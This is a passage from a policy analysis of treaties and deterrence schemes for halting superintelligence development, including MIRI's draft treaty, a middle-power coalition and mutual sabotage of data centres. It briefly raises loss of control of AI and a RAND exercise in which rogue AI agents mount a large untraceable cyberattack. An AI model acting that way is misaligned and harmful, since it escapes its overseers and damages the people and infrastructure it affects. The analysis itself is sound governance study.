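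The article also requires members' use of force to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical and state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action. The public statement would help with a problem that Schelling identified, because the target would know how to end the attack, though it may not believe the statement.

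The draft presumes that a country intends to build superintelligence whenever its unauthorised AI development breaks the limits, so an attacker would not have to prove that intention. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as many operations to train as the draft allows, so a member could treat a similar run in future as an attempt to build superintelligence. The presumption makes the rule easier to verify, and a low limit allows for better algorithms, which would produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. But a country could face military action for work that many experts would not consider dangerous.

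According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft is meant to avert war by giving governments workable alternatives. Scher and colleagues say they mention force openly because deterrence is central to the agreement, and they think leaders who understood the danger would probably accept limited strikes as a last resort. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should move governments to act. In the earlier example, that probability was enough to justify a strike on a nuclear-armed state only if the strike did not lead to nuclear war.

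The paper cites Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for Article XII. It says these precedents show that such measures are feasible, not that they will work. Neither Iran nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

### If the United States or China stays out

The draft depends on both the United States and China joining. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, its proactive decisions require their agreement, and inspectors from both countries must approve every training run between the two limits. Scher and colleagues expect that together the two could attract nearly every other country, or at least suppress AI development in those that stayed out.

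That is plausible for most countries. Russia might refuse, and its nuclear weapons would make an attack extremely dangerous, but it makes few advanced chips of its own. A joint American and Chinese embargo could probably keep it far from the frontier without a strike. MIRI's Technical Governance Team makes a similar argument in reply to critics who say the agreement would fail if any country stayed out. The team says a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere. Without the United States or China, though, the coalition would control much less.

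If China refused, the Executive Council would consist of the United States alone until it added other members. Countries that joined would let Washington decide the rules for their chips. The coalition could keep advanced chips from China, but American export controls already do much of this and have slowed Chinese laboratories without stopping them. Meanwhile, the treaty would halt work at American laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Washington would then have to accept a Chinese lead, leave the agreement, or threaten force.

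An American refusal would weaken the embargo more, because American companies design most AI chips and already own enormous numbers of them. To stop new supplies, China would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands. One Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. Taiwan and the Netherlands both rely on the United States for their security. The MIRI proposal suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections through a side agreement like the one covering its nuclear plants, but the United States is a party to that nuclear agreement.

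#### Cheating and leaving

If the United States and China both joined and China suspected a secret American project, the United States could veto a short-notice inspection, because every Executive Council member must consent to one. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft treaty partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence and giving both all the information the treaty's technical staff collect.

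Article XII, however, does not require a vote before an attack. China, for example, could therefore attack an American data centre under the treaty even though the United States could veto a council inspection of it. If the later review also needs consensus, as it seems to, China could block any finding that the attack was unjustified. The United States could still reject China's evidence, claim that the promise not to retaliate did not apply, and retaliate.

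A member may leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. With 100,000 H100s running at the speed the drafters assume for each chip, it would pass the treaty's upper limit in less than three hours and could finish a run a thousand times that limit in about four months. The other countries might therefore have to decide, well before the notice period ended, whether to attack.

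Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

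They also suggest that the United States and China could each install a switch in the other's chip clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down. Using the switch would be much faster and safer than bombing. But each country would have to trust the other not to use it during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and each would have an incentive to build a secret cluster without a switch.

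### A coalition of middle powers

A 2025 proposal by Amadori and co-authors is meant for middle powers, countries that can neither compete seriously in a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. It does not rely on either superpower joining first. The authors argue that a middle power may currently have little choice but to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. This strategy, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", offers no protection if the superpower loses control of its AI.

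The proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. These thresholds protect early signatories from having to confront a superpower while the coalition is too weak. The population threshold would be harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have well over a fifth of world GDP but only about 9 per cent of world population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

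Neither figure measures influence over AI well. The Netherlands has only about 1 per cent of world GDP, but no other country makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. A coalition with both countries could restrict new chip supplies far more than a richer one without them. But both are American allies, and joining would require them to act against the United States.

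Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider's AI research crossed successive red lines, all members would jointly impose tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim self-defence, arguing that the research was equivalent to an imminent armed attack. Most lawyers would reject that claim, for the reasons given in the previous section.

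The two proposals could be combined, because Amadori and co-authors suggest using verification rules like MIRI's. The proposals differ mainly in who would enforce the agreement and against whom.

| | MIRI draft | Middle-power proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The United States and China | Countries with 20% of world GDP and population |
| Whom it must restrain | Other countries, and any member that cheats or leaves | Chiefly the United States and China |
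| Who decides to act | The Executive Council by consensus, but any member may use force | All members together, under rules fixed in advance |
| Economic pressure | No chips for outsiders, then sanctions | Bans on AI trade, rising to complete isolation |
| Force | Sabotage, seizure and strikes as a last resort | A claimed right of self-defence in extreme cases |
| Answer to retaliation | Members promise not to retaliate | Members share the losses |

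### Retaliation, defection and timing

A superpower facing economic isolation would almost certainly retaliate. Amadori and co-authors reply that joint penalties would spread the retaliation across the whole coalition. That would help if the superpower punished every member equally, but it could cut off only one or two of them, or exempt any country that dropped its penalties. Washington could also threaten to withdraw military protection, which would hardly affect some members but would alarm South Korea.

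The risk of military retaliation is even harder to share. Even middle powers with nuclear weapons, such as Britain and France, could not attack data centres in the United States or China without risking their own destruction. Their threat to attack would be believable only if they were convinced that an AI disaster would otherwise destroy them.

With fixed penalties, every member would know in advance what to do when an outsider crossed a red line. That would avoid the paralysis of 1936, when each government waited for another to confront Germany in the Rhineland. But members might still fail to impose the penalties. The members of the League of Nations had promised to act against an aggressor, yet they kept selling oil to Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

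Amadori and co-authors expect defection to become less tempting as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose more of their trade. They argue that each superpower could eventually weaken the other badly by joining, since the last one outside would be completely isolated. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked this way, but joining that treaty did not mean giving up an advantage that might decide a country's future. The first superpower to join an AI coalition would have to stop its work while its rival continued, so joining would make sense only if isolation was likely to stop the rival before it finished.

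The speed of AI progress therefore affects how well the penalties work, because they have less time to add up if superintelligence is close. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government expects superintelligence to bring it a gain of 100 and gives its programme a 50 per cent chance of success, so continuing is worth 50. Isolation would impose a loss of 10 a year. If superintelligence is six years away, the total loss is 60 and the government should stop. If it is two years away, the loss is only 20, and the coalition would have to inflict more than 25 a year to change the decision.

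Amadori and co-authors accept this point. They think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if countries adopt the agreement early. They add that superpowers close to superintelligence might endure enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and that more extreme measures might then be necessary. Scher and colleagues also want governments to begin soon, with transparency and confidence-building measures that could lead in stages to a full treaty. The US-China incident channel could be an early step of that kind, but neither country has yet agreed to let the other count its chips.

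## Whether threats against data centres would restrain the United States or China

The treaty proposals begin with a group of states agreeing on limits. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival powers would hold one another back even without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They predicted that if one country tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that a government that expected this would have good reason not to try. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

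### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

A country with the only superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them permanently. If it lost control of the system, everyone could die. Its rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly. They would start by spying on it. If they grew alarmed, they could covertly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on the computers, then fire missiles at data centres or their power supplies. As a last step, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

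The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

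Several measures are meant to keep mutual sabotage from turning into war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, and would use mild sabotage before anything worse. They would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them so heavily that rivals panicked. They would let each other see enough to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a chatbot service.

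Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will act and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

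| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a long delay | 28% |
| China causes a long delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes a long delay and the United States carries on | 17% |

The last row is the dangerous outcome, because two nuclear powers would be in open conflict with neither giving way. If the chance of the United States backing down were 40 per cent instead of 60, the probability of that outcome would rise to 25 per cent and the probability of success would fall to 17. Delaney's numbers are personal judgments, and nobody has data that could settle a disagreement between 40 and 60 per cent.

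### Can rivals see the dangerous project?

Satellite photographs can show a government how many large data centres a rival has, but not whether its algorithms have improved. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed much less computing power than they expected. The opposite mistake is also possible. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence and attack.

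China would probably know more about an American project than the United States would know about a Chinese one, because American laboratories have weak security, while Chinese ones work closely with a government that can monitor its own citizens far more freely. An American threat would therefore be more likely than a Chinese one to be based on a mistake, which makes it harder to reassure China that it would be safe if it stayed within the limits.

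Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce the danger through inspections and regular talks. They are right that governments could panic without MAIM, but a government that has already prepared to sabotage a rival can act on a false alarm faster than one that has not. Developers who expect sabotage also have more reason to hide their work.

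MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals admit inspectors, but without inspectors the state making the threat may not know when to carry it out. It could threaten something else the rival values to get inspectors in, but that would be ordinary coercion, which is difficult against a strong state.

### Is there a clear threshold?

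Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest setting the threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They single it out because it could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one, and because people would have little control over the resulting systems.

No single event marks the start of an intelligence recursion. Laboratories automate their research gradually, and a government could keep its companies' automation just within what its rivals seemed willing to tolerate. MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming will probably also be good at AI research, so an outsider could not easily tell whether it was built for the forbidden purpose or a commercial one. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model can do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training.

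Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

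These examples are weaker than they look. In peacetime, a country gains little by doing slightly more damage to a rival's power grid, whereas each improvement in AI is useful in itself, so a country has a reason to keep approaching the threshold. Vague threats may deter a sudden large advance, but they are unlikely to stop hundreds of small, profitable ones.

Analysts also disagree about how much time there would be to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, while some critics think it could take days or weeks. MIRI would avoid the question by drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Violations would be far easier to detect, but both countries already do these things on a vast scale, so enforcement would mean compelling them to stop, not just deterring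 a new project.

### Could an attack stop the work?

Frontier training is vulnerable in some ways. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and the chips come from a supply chain that a powerful state could disrupt for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting the data centres and the supply chain would take so much time and money that a country that tried would lose ground in the AI race.

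MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow AI development. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI hardware would have to reach different kinds of machines run by different companies, and any of those companies could limit the damage by switching off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a developer could move its work to another site or spread it over many.

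How soon a country could recover depends mostly on its supply of new chips. Suppose its stock of AI chips doubles every year and deliveries continue after an attack. Over the next year it would receive as many chips as it had before the attack. It could replace half its stock in about seven months and all of it in a year. These figures assume that it has working buildings and enough electricity, so the real delay could be longer. The delay could also be shorter for the most important project, because the government could take chips from less important users.

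The United States would recover faster than China under these assumptions, because it can buy far more advanced chips. Stopping chip deliveries would delay either country much longer than destroying its data centres. But most of the chip factories are in Taiwan, so the attacker would have to strike or blockade a third party, and would lose its own supply of chips too.

Attacking late in a project is even less useful. Barnett notes that ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on different machines, as well as versions saved during training. A government that waited for strong evidence of danger might destroy the data centre after its rival had copied the model elsewhere.

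### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already been attacked in a war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their new campaign against Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain when it came down nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

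Amazon divides its Emirati data centres into three separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attacks badly disrupted two of the three, and banks, payment companies and delivery services in the region had outages. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could resume before Amazon repaired the buildings.

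The attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can put large commercial data centres out of action, and that backups designed for accidents may fail when an enemy hits several sites at once. They also show how quickly computing can move. A company training a frontier model would find moving harder than a bank would, because few places have enough suitable chips. Once it found enough chips, though, it could restart training from a saved version of the model.

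Iran's attacks show little about coercing the American government. Iran was fighting back in a war and was not demanding that Washington stop an AI project. The attacks harmed an American company and customers who were mostly in the Gulf, and the United States kept fighting. The attacks also don't show how Washington would respond to a Chinese strike on data centres in Virginia or Texas, because the United States was already at war with Iran, which could do it far less harm than China could.

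### Would a nuclear power hit back?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM is that fear of nuclear retaliation might stop a state from attacking a rival's AI projects. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American AI would have to take that seriously, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. They might prefer the risk that an American superintelligence would dominate them to the risk of nuclear war.

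This is much the same American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague thresholds can work. If it has helped deter rivals' attacks on the power grid, it should also help deter their attacks on data centres, especially if the American government said it considered them just as important. The threat therefore supports deterrence in general, but it also protects a country that is building superintelligence.

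Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not depend on the target knowing who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the saboteur stays hidden. That is plausible for a campaign meant only to slow the work. But they also want early attacks to show a rival how worried the attacker is and how far it is prepared to go. An anonymous attack cannot do that, and it leaves the target not knowing whose demands to meet. An attacker that admits responsibility can make a demand but invites retaliation.

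A gradual approach might still be safer than an immediate missile strike. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this approach depends on the milder methods working. They think the situation would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving only missiles.

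### What crisis exercises have tested

No published role-playing exercise or survey of good quality seems to have tested whether leaders would strike a rival's AI project, or whether the rival would then stop work on it. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, provides the closest evidence. It describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior advisers. They faced a huge cyberattack that the government could not trace and that turned out to involve rogue AI agents. RAND ran the same scenario four times with different people.

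Participants in the exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. That makes hidden sabotage look riskier, since the victim of an untraced attack might retaliate against the wrong country. But four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would make that mistake, and no participant had to decide whether to attack a rival's data centres or obey an ultimatum.

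MIRI describes less formal evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. MIRI recalls no game in which spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes halted AI development. It acknowledges that the sample is small but doesn't give the number of games or players. The people running the games had to decide how well sabotage worked, so the results may reflect their opinions more than the players' choices.

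*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. In the model, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and possible pre-emptive strikes make the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. The model supports the prediction that rivals would interfere with each other, but mutual sabotage could go on for years without either side agreeing to stop.

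### When the prize seems worth any cost

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if its rivals carried the threat out. So it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a government expects superintelligence to bring a gain of 100, and thinks sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of preventing it. Suppose also that the attacks would do 5 worth of other damage whether or not they worked. Continuing development is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, while stopping is worth nothing, so the threat of sabotage does not deter the government. It would stop if the attacks did more than 10 worth of other damage, or if stopping brought it something worth more than 5.

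The extra damage would have to come from attacks on targets outside the project. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on such punishment, which is more likely than sabotage limited to AI to lead to war. It is much safer for a rival to offer a reward for stopping. The obvious reward is to stop its own work too, so that neither side has to fear losing. Delaney thinks China would probably accept this if it was frightened enough to attack, and that its acceptance would make an American slowdown easier to negotiate. The threat might then help to start talks, but the rival's restraint would make stopping worthwhile.

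Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. If it refused all talks and kept fortifying its data centres, its rivals would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a government would continue at any cost once it expected such a response.

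That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but a treaty that bans superintelligence needs the work to stop. A delay would help such a treaty only if governments used the time to negotiate or to make AI safer.

American politics could help or hinder a settlement. Delaney expects most voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, which would help. But giving in to Chinese sabotage would look weak, and a president might continue for that reason alone. He suggests that Washington could avoid the embarrassment by saying it was slowing down over its own safety worries. MIRI adds that because private companies do most of the work, a government may let them race ahead for fear that any interference would end its chance of winning.

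### Exposed or protected data centres

MAIM works only while each side can damage the other's projects, so it oddly requires governments to leave their own projects vulnerable. According to Delaney, a government that wanted to encourage MAIM would build data centres away from other important infrastructure and would not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch and sabotage its projects without using missiles. Few governments would be happy to tell their companies to accept weaker protection against foreign spies. Weak security would also help rivals steal a model and continue the work themselves.

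*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to keep operating after an attack, so that attacking it would achieve little. The paper draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy and so had less reason to fear a surprise attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

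The Cold War comparison applies only in part. A submarine that survives an attack can retaliate but does not become more powerful each month, whereas an AI project that survives could go on to give its owner the advantage that rivals fear. Protecting data centres therefore makes an attack less tempting today but could make rivals more afraid of what happens later. This protection would reassure them much more if it came with limits they could check.

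Leaving data centres exposed gives both sides a way to stop a project, but also a reason to attack before the other side improves its defences. Neither exposing them nor protecting them makes a leading AI state choose to stop. A government that wanted to stay in the race could protect its data centres and threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney say it is not obvious that this would be riskier than accepting MAIM without clear rules.

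### How long the option of restraint will last

All these proposals assume that dangerous AI needs large, visible data centres. Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Chips could spread to too many places to track, companies could learn to train models across many small sites, or someone could release a dangerous model that anyone could copy. Barnett considers some such changes almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms, because nobody can make researchers forget a method that works.

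Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would need about 11,000 chips after two years at the slowest rate, and fewer than 30 at the fastest. At the slowest rate, training would still require large buildings that inspectors could monitor and an attacker could hit, but at the fastest it would fit in a small server room.

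This gives governments a reason to act early, but not necessarily by using force. Barnett recommends steps that threaten nobody, such as requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chip production concentrated, and having the United States and China share information about their largest data centres. He cites the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring despite deep distrust, but doubts that leaders would accept similar monitoring for AI today.

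Barnett overlooks a difference in risk when expecting leaders who restrained their own AI to enforce limits on others as well. Suppose a government would lose 50 by pausing its own programme, but would remove a 1 per cent chance of extinction. That chance counts as a loss of 100 on the scale used earlier, so the government should pause. But in the earlier example, the chance of extinction had to be nearly 7 per cent before a strike on a nuclear-armed rival was worthwhile, even if the strike did not lead to nuclear war. A government could therefore sincerely restrain itself and still refuse to attack, much as Britain gave up its own slave trade but would not risk a war over American ships.

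Force could also rule out other ways of restraining the two countries. A strike on data centres could start a direct war between the United States and China, which Barnett warns would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible and might increase the pressure on both to build more advanced systems. The joint inspections in his plan also require both governments to take part.
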